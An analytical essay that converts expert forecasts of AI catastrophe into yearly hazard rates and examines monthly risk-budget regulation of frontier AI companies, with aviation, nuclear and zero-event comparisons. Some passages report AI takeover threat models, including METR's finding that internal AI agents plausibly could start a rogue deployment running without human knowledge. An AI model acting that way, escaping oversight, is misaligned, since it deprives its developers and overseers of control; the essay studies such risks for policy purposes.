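Spreading the 2100 figure evenly across the years causes a different error. It understates the risk by 2050, because the panel expects more danger per year before mid-century than after it. A 10 percent risk by 2100 works out at 0.14 percent a year, which implies 3.4 percent by 2050 instead of the panel's 5 percent. In the slow scenario, the same method gives 0.7 percent by 2050 instead of 1 percent.

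The experts' answers are round numbers, so some of these differences, such as the gap between 0.22 and 0.21 percent, mean little. The later halving in the rapid scenario is harder to dismiss as rounding, since a steady rate of 0.21 percent would have required a forecast of about 14 percent by 2100. In the slow scenario, the peak between 2030 and 2050 would disappear if the 2050 forecast were 0.63 percent, which someone who answers in whole percentages might well round up to 1.

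### Why the implied rate changes

Uncertainty about a fixed yearly rate makes the implied rate fall over time, so the decline in the rapid scenario doesn't show that the panel expects the world to become safer. For example, a gamma distribution over hazard rates, with a mean of 0.29 percent a year and a shape parameter of 0.08, gives risks of 1.2, 5 and 10 percent by 2030, 2050 and 2100, almost exactly the panel's figures for rapid progress. A forecaster who expected a dangerous transition followed by a safer period could also give these three figures.

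Uncertainty about a fixed rate can't explain the slow scenario's rising rate. Taken at face value, the rise means the experts expect the danger to grow after 2030, probably because slow progress until then only postpones powerful AI.

The panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, covered the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most non-physical work at a comparable cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the chance of agreement was 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent by those years.

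The same formula turns these into yearly arrival rates of 1.6 percent until 2039, 2.6 percent from then to 2050, 2.7 percent to 2065 and 2.0 percent for the rest of the century. Half of the arrivals between 2050 and 2100 come by 2065. If the slow scenario's risk after 2050 followed the same timing, its rate would be 0.034 percent a year until 2065 and 0.015 percent afterwards, instead of 0.020 percent throughout.

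Risk in the rapid scenario could be even more concentrated. If all of the hazard between 2030 and 2050 fell in the first five years, the rate would be 0.82 percent a year then and zero for the next fifteen years. The panel's figures fit that path as well as they fit a steady 0.21 percent a year.

### Combining the scenarios

Anyone who doesn't know which scenario will come about needs a weighted average of the survival probabilities at each date:

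S(t) = w_slow × S_slow(t) + w_moderate × S_moderate(t) + w_rapid × S_rapid(t).

The weights are the chances of the three scenarios. The published highlights of the ninth wave include no figures for the moderate scenario, in which AI is an effective collaborator. This scenario lies between the other two, so one reasonable guess is the geometric mean of the slow and rapid forecasts, which is 0.28 percent for 2030, 2.2 percent for 2050 and 4.5 percent for 2100.

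The panel's own weights are also hard to interpret as probabilities. In 2025 the average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The institute first published these figures as probabilities, but changed the wording after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. A panelist who felt certain of moderate progress, but expected colleagues to disagree about how to describe it, could have given these same answers. The probabilities of the slow and rapid scenarios may therefore be lower than these figures.

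*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a different survey with very similar scenarios, did ask for probabilities. It collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent.

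| Source of weights | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts' expected shares | 0.39% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 0.31% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Superforecasters in Karger and colleagues | 0.28% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

These results can be partly checked against expert forecasts that have no scenario attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the ninth wave for such forecasts of 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, and the bottom two rows match them closely. But the LEAP weights would also match if moderate progress were only as dangerous as slow progress, so this agreement doesn't establish which weights are right. Depending on whether the moderate scenario is as safe as the slow one, as dangerous as the rapid one, or somewhere in between, the economists' weights give anything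 from 3.1 to 6.9 percent by 2100.

All these weights may be out of date. The eighth wave's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. A forecaster who now gave 50 percent to rapid progress, 40 percent to moderate and 10 percent to slow would get a 7.0 percent risk by 2100.

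Averaging the yearly rates instead of the survival probabilities overstates the risk, again because of Jensen's inequality. With the panel's small numbers the error is trivial, and the economists' weights give 4.33 percent by 2100 instead of 4.29. It becomes serious when one scenario is very dangerous. If rapid progress carried a 75 percent risk and slow progress 2 percent, and both were equally likely, the correct risk would be 38.5 percent, but averaging the yearly rates would give 50.5 percent.

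The combined forecast will also be out of date by 2031, when people should have a good idea of how fast AI has progressed. With the economists' weights, it implies rates of 0.07 percent a year until 2030, 0.09 percent until 2050 and 0.04 percent after that. If progress has been rapid, people should then use about 0.21 percent a year instead, and if it has been slow, about 0.05 percent. The combined rate of 0.09 percent would be about right only if progress has been moderate, in which case the geometric-mean guess implies 0.10 percent.

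### Smaller disasters

The panel also forecast a much less extreme event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, it had a 25 percent chance of coming by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035.

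If we read "if it happens" as "if it happens by 2050", the experts' cumulative risks are 15.5 percent by 2031 (0.25 × 62), 31 percent by 2035 and 62 percent by 2050.

| Period | Experts: risk by end of period | Experts: yearly rate | Superforecasters: risk by end of period | Superforecasters: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% | 35% | 6.0% |
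| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% | 70% | 5.2% |

The logarithm matters for risks this large. The hazard rate implied by the experts' forecasts falls by only about a fifth after 2035, while the yearly increase in cumulative risk falls by nearly half, from 3.9 percentage points between 2032 and 2035 to 2.1 points afterwards. The later increases are smaller mainly because the first event has already happened by 2035 in 31 percent of cases.

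Extending the experts' first yearly rate to 2050 gives a cumulative probability of 53 percent, somewhat below their forecast of 62 percent. A constant rate of 3.9 percent a year fits their forecasts fairly well, giving 20 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. That rate is nearly 50 times the constant rate that would produce the panel's 2 percent risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

These rates describe only the first such event. A 62 percent chance of at least one event by 2050 means about one event on average if events are independent, and more if they cluster.

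### The 2022 tournament and a survey of AI safety leaders

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Clancy used its pandemic forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. Those figures correspond to 0.29 and 0.12 percent a year.

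The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent by 2030 and 2.13 percent by 2100. These forecasts imply a rate of 0.0012 percent a year before 2030 and 0.031 percent a year afterwards, an increase by a factor of 25. Extending the first rate to 2100 gives a risk of 0.1 percent, less than a twentieth of their actual forecast.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release. LEAP's experts gave 0.3 percent by 2030, 30 times the superforecasters' figure, although part of that difference may come from comparing different kinds of forecasters.

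People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent, which equal 0.39 and 0.56 percent a year at a constant rate. The group was self-selected, and the question covered more than deaths. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

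A constant rate fits this group's views badly. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, so many of them probably expect the danger to come early. If half of the cumulative hazard implied by the 25 percent forecast fell in the first ten years, the rate would be 1.4 percent a year in that decade and 0.2 percent a year afterwards. With a forecast for only one date, we can't tell how the respondents would spread the hazard over time.

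### Medians from different people

The LEAP figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are separate medians, and the expert in the middle for one date may not be in the middle for another. Yearly rates calculated from these medians may therefore not match any one expert's beliefs. In the invented example below, three forecasters produce the same medians as the panel did for rapid progress.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate, 2031–2050 | Yearly rate, 2051–2100 |
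|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 0.25% | 0.61% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| Forecaster C | 4% | 6% | 7% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Median at each date | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Mean at each date | 1.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 0.14% | 0.25% |

The medians imply that the danger halves after 2050, although two of the three forecasters expect it to more than double. The means are safer to convert, because the average of several survival curves is also a possible survival curve, that of someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. An analyst who has the individual answers can also calculate each person's rates before summarising them. The institute did something similar for AI's share of total risk, calculating the ratio for every respondent before taking the median.

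A median can also conceal a split between two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants, divided into a concerned group and a sceptical one. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12 percent. The higher figure implies a hazard 186 times as large as the lower one does. A median of all participants would depend mostly on how many came from each group, whereas averaging the two groups' figures equally gives a 10 percent risk.

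Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to settle that dispute. Someone who began with equal confidence in both groups would still give the concerned group's view a 44 percent chance of being right.

### Wording and definitions

The format in which a survey asks for a probability can affect the yearly rate more than any choice made in the conversion. In a public survey connected with the XPT, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of dying from lightning. At a constant rate, the first answer is about 0.07 percent a year and the second is about one in a billion a year.

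An employee of the institute, commenting on the XPT announcement, expected a weaker effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about these risks, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a sceptic replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates by a factor of a thousand. Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee skill at estimating its risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports on large surveys of AI researchers, warns that the respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

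Definitions of "catastrophe" differ just as much. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them each more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A 10 percent chance over five years is 2.1 percent a year, about 30 times the rate implied by LEAP's expert forecasts for the period to 2030. But in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. A million deaths is about 0.01 percent of the world's population, while LEAP's threshold is 10 percent.

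LEAP's smaller harm event is a closer comparison, since it has the same $100 billion threshold. Its experts gave a 15.5 percent chance of any such event by 2031. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent over a similar period. The two surveys are hard to reconcile unless the 18 risks overlap heavily, with one disaster counting under several headings, or much of the expected harm was intangible. The possible overlap makes it a mistake to add the 18 rates together.

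### Figures without a date

People in AI circles often give their "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number to avoid keeping track of a complicated question. Nobody can convert a P(doom) to a yearly rate unless it comes with a date.

Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years, which works out to at least 1.05 percent a year. The estimate does not cover later years, and extending the same yearly rate to 2100 would raise the cumulative risk from 10 percent to more than 50 percent.

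A forecast with a vague date gives a range of yearly rates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That is 1.4 percent a year if "a few decades" means 20 years, and 0.7 percent if it means 40.

Other figures depend on an event instead of a date. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) usually means the chance of human extinction this century, but that some estimates give the chance of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people. The second kind is a step risk, so converting it to a yearly rate also requires a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

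Suppose AGI carries a 10 percent chance of extinction when it arrives, with no danger before or after, and its timing follows LEAP's forecasts. The cumulative risk is then 2 percent by 2039, 4 percent by 2050, 6 percent by 2065 and 8 percent by 2100, and the rate never exceeds about 0.2 percent a year. Someone certain that the same AGI will arrive within ten years would place the full 10 percent in the coming decade, at an average of 1.05 percent a year.

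## Setting monthly risk limits that hold total risk down

A regulator who wants to cap the risk of an AI catastrophe starts with the total risk they will tolerate and divides it among months and companies, whereas a forecaster starts with a rate and works out the total.

### The risk budget

Hazards add up over time and across companies, so a tolerated total works like a budget. If cᵢ(t) is the limit on company i's hazard in month t, the chance of catastrophe stays at or below P as long as

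Σ cᵢ(t) ≤ -ln(1 - P), summing over all companies and months.

A regulator who tolerates a total risk of 10 percent can divide a cumulative hazard of 0.105 among companies and months. If N companies all have the same limit in each of T months, each company's monthly limit is -ln(1 - P)/(N × T), where P is the total risk tolerated. The table shows this limit for three companies.

| Tolerated total | Over 18 months | Over 30 months | Over 10 years |
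|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.019% | 0.011% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 0.95% | 0.57% | 0.14% |

Every budget needs an end date, because any fixed monthly limit eventually uses up the total, however low it is.

The budget still works if one month's risk depends on what happened in earlier months, provided that assessors update their estimates every month. Each limit then applies to the chance of catastrophe given everything known so far, which is the probability used in the chain rule to calculate total risk. The budget can fail if assessors estimate the risk only once, at the start.

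### A limit of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a limit of this kind. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The paper describes four options for the government: pausing work on stronger models, reserving most computing power for customers and safety research, letting companies do AI research only with older models, or capping the existential risk that each company incurs per month. The group considers the cap the best option if the government implements it well, but also the one that needs the most preparation.

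Under the cap, several outside organisations would get the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the company's risk for a set future period, and a weighted average of their estimates would be the official figure. They have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can correct an irreversible takeover afterwards.

In the worked example behind Gan's scenario, the 18-month path at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of takeover, and the cap reduces it to about 40 percent. The group says that with three companies, this means an average of roughly 1 percent a month.

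A total risk of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Dividing that by 3 companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month, so the group's figure is right for that period. The full-speed risk of 75 percent corresponds to 2.6 percent per company per month, so the cap has to remove nearly two thirds of the hazard.

But a company that slows down to meet the cap will take longer than 18 months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, which suggests that development could take about 30 months. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 0.9, or a 59 percent risk. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit of 0.57 percent a month per company.

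The number of companies matters just as much. Five companies that each carry a 1 percent risk per month reach the same 59 percent total risk in 18 months. A regulator could limit this growth in risk by capping the industry's total and reducing every company's share when a new one joins.

The 40 percent in the example is the group's guess at what the United States could achieve alone, and the group doesn't suggest anyone should be content with it. A government that tolerated a total risk of only 1 percent would have to limit each company's monthly risk to about 1 in 5,400, even if the path took only 18 months.

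### When the companies' risks are linked

Adding the companies' risks together assumes that the risks are independent. If all three companies use the same flawed training method, that flaw could cause a takeover at any of them, and the sum counts it three times. If all of the risk is shared in this way and each company's risk is 1 percent a month, the combined risk is also 1 percent a month.

Adding can also give too low a total. If a thief steals a model from one company and uses it to break into the others, an assessor who looks at each company alone will miss this danger. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and that short-term assessments of one company can easily leave out the resulting risk.

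The table shows the total risk from three companies when assessors, looking at each company alone, put its risk at exactly 1 percent a month. In the last two rows, each company also has a 1 percent monthly chance of a lesser failure, such as a theft. The first lesser failure raises the takeover hazard at the other two companies for the rest of the period, and later ones have no further effect.

| How the companies' risks are related | 18 months | 30 months |
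|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42% | 59% |
| Half of each company's risk has a shared cause | 30% | 45% |
| All of it has a shared cause | 16% | 26% |
| A lesser failure doubles the others' hazard | 46% | 66% |
| A lesser failure multiplies the others' hazard by five | 54% | 76% |

A regulator who doesn't know which case applies can still use the sum of the companies' estimates as an upper bound on the chance of at least one takeover, as long as each estimate includes the dangers that come from the other companies. Shared causes can then only make the limit stricter than necessary.

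Companies have little reason to keep to such a limit voluntarily. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one ruins all three. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the hazard that speed adds to the industry's total. Labs that set a common pace would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. Competing labs would demand a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce the full-speed path, so the ratio illustrates the incentive rather than measuring it. In all of Gan's cases, which go up to five labs, total risk rises with each additional lab if every lab added brings its own hazard.

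### Flat and rising limits

The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the 1 percent average. In Gan's scenario, described earlier, three labs at full speed stay below a combined 3 percent a month for the first 11 months. A flat limit of 1 percent each would therefore not slow any of them during that time. By the time it began to slow them, the labs would have used 0.14 of the 0.34 that it allowed, and the unused remainder would have lapsed.

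A monthly limit that rises with capability puts more of the risk budget where the hazard is hardest to reduce, but it is also riskier if the path takes longer than planned. Each schedule below allows three companies a total risk of 40 percent over 18 months.

| Limit per company per month | Total if the last limit stays in force for 30 months |
|---|---|
| 0.95% throughout | 57% |
| 0.5% for 12 months, then 1.84% | 69% |
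| 1.2% for 12 months, then 0.44% | 49% |

The regulator could instead give each company a cumulative budget, with unused risk carried over. This fixes the total however long the path takes, but it would let a cautious company save its whole allowance for one very dangerous month. If all three companies did this in the same month, they would create a 40 percent risk, so a cumulative budget probably also needs a loose monthly ceiling. A company that has used up its allowance may have to withdraw its existing models as well as stop training, because those models still carry state risk.

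### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

A government worried about a foreign rival will want to limit delay as well as danger. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee limits on both. In the main scenario, the risk ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

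On their own, these two promises guarantee very little. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The actual risk depends on how the labs comply. If they slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling and move the spare computing power into safety research, they use the whole year of delay and the risk is still 64.5 percent. The rule described earlier that restricts research computing from the start also uses a year of delay, but it lowers the risk by 59 percentage points.

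The ceiling lowers risk so little here because it delays development only near the end, when little hazard remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers late delays because it expects stronger AI to make each month of safety research worth more. In Gan's model, if the productivity of safety research triples along the path, a ceiling that uses a year of delay lowers the risk by 65 points, about as much as restricting research computing does. The case for a risk ceiling over simpler rules therefore depends heavily on how much AI will help with safety research.

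A monthly ceiling can even raise the total risk, because it lowers the hazard in the worst months but makes it last much longer. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the labs need 25 extra months to comply, and the total risk rises to 82 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, they need 52 extra months and the total risk is 95 percent.

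Gan then works out how productive safety research has to be for the labs to keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the labs have 30. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value, the labs can't keep both promises under any rule.

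This calculation leaves no computing power for building the models, so 0.57 is a minimum that may not be enough. Gan shows that one policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Under this policy, the labs spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original research takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The total risk is 8 percent at 0.69 of the assumed productivity and 2 percent at the full value. Gan doesn't establish whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

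Under this plan, customers get no service from the labs until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have had. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, a version with 7.5 months of initial research reduces that loss to 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent risk.

Some of these results hold when the assumptions change. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the ceiling falls to match, to about 0.34 percent per company. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But if half the safety knowledge stops being useful as models advance, the policy needs 1.07 times the assumed productivity, which nobody has measured.

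A path with low total risk can also exceed a monthly ceiling. The 12-month pause discussed earlier, after which the labs return to their usual share of safety research, has a total risk of 15 percent, but its hazard reaches about 0.13 a month at the end, more than twice the ceiling. The labs in the 64.5 percent case, by contrast, stay within the ceiling throughout. A regulator who cares mainly about total risk should therefore limit it directly. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would do this, although safety research would still have to produce enough knowledge before the deadline.

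### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The AI Futures Project calls its own limit of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure condition at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour. Its limit works out to about one chance in 73,000 per hour, which is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a far worse event.

Aviation regulators derived their figure from a risk budget based on accident counts. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit.

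The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. A company with a 1 percent chance of causing a takeover each month has an 11 percent chance of causing one within a year, more than 1,000 times the nuclear benchmark. Small risks still add up across many sites. If 400 reactors each met the benchmark exactly and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one damaged core in a decade would be 33 percent.

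Five cores have suffered such damage, in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American benchmark, although the record includes other countries and older designs. Counting accidents instead of cores gives about one per 6,700. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three. A safety analysis that treated the three reactors as independent would have put the chance of losing all of them in the same week at practically zero.

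Engineers can use records like these to correct their limits, but a limit on AI takeover has to rely on judgement. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts tended to agree with basing AI risk limits on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), but they agreed more strongly with the concern that such limits might not apply to AI (0.82).

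### Published assessments of AI risk

A monthly limit can be enforced only if someone publishes a monthly probability or at least gives it to the regulator. AI companies and their outside reviewers have mostly rated risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's August report breaks this risk down into products of several factors but rates the factors in words too.

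Nobody can add up ratings such as "low" without knowing what probabilities they stand for. If "low" meant a risk of 0.01 percent a month per company, three companies would create a total risk of about 0.5 percent over 18 months. At 0.1 percent a month the total would be 5 percent, and at 1 percent it would be 42 percent.

Outside assessors have some of the access that the AI Futures Project's plan requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's assessment lacks the quantitative risk estimate that the plan would need.

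METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks what can be learned from a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Good answers would help an assessor estimate a monthly probability, but the estimate would still take a lot of judgement.

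Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, who supported a threshold for unacceptable risk with an average score of 1.25. The experts agreed almost as strongly, at 1.23, that such thresholds are hard to apply because reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. Their average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block a model's release.

They were more worried, at 1.44, that companies would play down their risks to stay under a limit. Independent assessors would help, but they face pressure too. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. The AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby the assessors, and warns that a government could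 use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

Assessors must also agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project suggests early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. If the limit covers only takeovers that become visible within the month, a company could make a takeover inevitable in March, but the risk would not count against its limit until the takeover became visible in June. The limit should therefore apply to the risk that a month's actions create, whenever the harm appears.

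Errors in the monthly estimates carry over into the estimate of total risk. If assessors consistently estimate the risk at half its true level, three companies that each appear to meet a 1 percent monthly limit for 18 months together run a 66 percent risk of takeover.

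## Testing a projection against the record and against other models

An error like that could go unnoticed for years. Suppose three companies each run a 2 percent monthly risk of causing a takeover, but assessors put it at 1 percent. The chance of a year without a takeover is then 48 percent, compared with 70 percent if the assessors are right, so a quiet year does little to show which figure is correct.

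### What an event-free record rules out

If the annual probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without the event is (1 - p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -3.00.

For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this the Rule of Three and describes it as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

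Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule of three, those 81 years give a 95 percent upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7 percent a year (3.6 without the approximation). At that rate, the chance of a nuclear attack in the next century is between 97 and 98 percent. The record sets no lower bound above zero, so on its own it is consistent with almost any level of risk over a century.

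| Years without the event | Upper bound per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 81 | 3.6% | 31% | 97.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Over a horizon of T years, the bound is 1 - 0.05^(T/n), where n is the length of the record in years. When the horizon is as long as the record, the bound is 95 percent, regardless of the record's length.

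Dividing a record into shorter periods adds no information. About 48 months have passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of 6 percent a month. That is equivalent to 53 percent a year, the same bound we get by counting the record as four years. For the same reason, a regulator who wanted to confirm a limit of 1 percent a month from the record alone would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which would take three companies more than eight years.

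An upper bound is also a poor best estimate. Statisticians often use Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) as neutral priors, and after the same 81 years these give century risks of 55 and 33 percent. Both are far below 97 percent, and they differ only because the priors differ.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent level. Suppose three independent kinds of disaster have each been absent for 81 years. Each then has a bound of 3.6 percent a year, and adding the three gives about 11 percent. But because none of them has happened in those 81 years, the bound on their total is also 3.6 percent. If the total hazard were 11 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a disaster would be one in 8,000.

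Clustering weakens the bound, because a record with no attacks limits only the rate at which clusters begin. If each attack triggers an average of 0.5 further attacks, the long-run rate of attacks could be about 7.4 percent a year.

### Records that only survivors can read

The Rule of Three also assumes that someone would be left to record the event. This is true of a nuclear attack on one city, but not of human extinction.

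If 1,000 worlds faced an extinction risk of 5 percent a year and another 1,000 faced a risk of 0.1 percent, people would remain after 81 years in about 16 worlds of the first kind and 922 of the second. Survivors of both kinds would have a record without extinction. If both kinds of world exist, a survivor should bet on being in a safer one, since nearly 60 times as many of those survive. If only one world exists, the record may carry no information about the risk, because anyone able to examine it was bound to find no extinction, whatever the risk. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

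Beard and colleagues call the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow" and note that most risk estimates ignore it. They also describe a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to consider near misses, which leave people alive to record them.

### The bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this kind of bound to the whole history of the species. The oldest undisputed modern human fossils they used, from Ethiopia, are about 195,000 years old, which they rounded to 200,000. They assumed a constant extinction rate and found the rates at which the chance of surviving that long becomes implausibly small. The table gives those rates for two thresholds and three starting points.

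| Record | Rate that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.11 percent a century. Ord's estimate for natural risks, one in 10,000 (0.01 percent) this century, is well below that and just below the bound for the genus at the 10 percent level.

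The figures for the genus are less reliable as limits on the risk to our own species, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several human species died out during those two million years. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that the paper cites, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is above the tightest bound of 1.2 but far below the bounds from the record of modern humans.

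Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether observer selection could have misled them. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record. In their first model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the bound rises by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

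The bias is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the step. Suppose humans go extinct after 1,000 years on average, and the step normally takes a million. The few lineages that take the step before dying out do so after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would therefore find a short history, and one of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

Two other models, in which the step becomes more likely over time or has several stages, also give limited bias unless early success is almost impossible. The bias is larger in a model where the step takes a fixed time. If science could not arise in less than 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of survival would count as evidence, and the first bound would weaken to about 1 in 4,300 a year.

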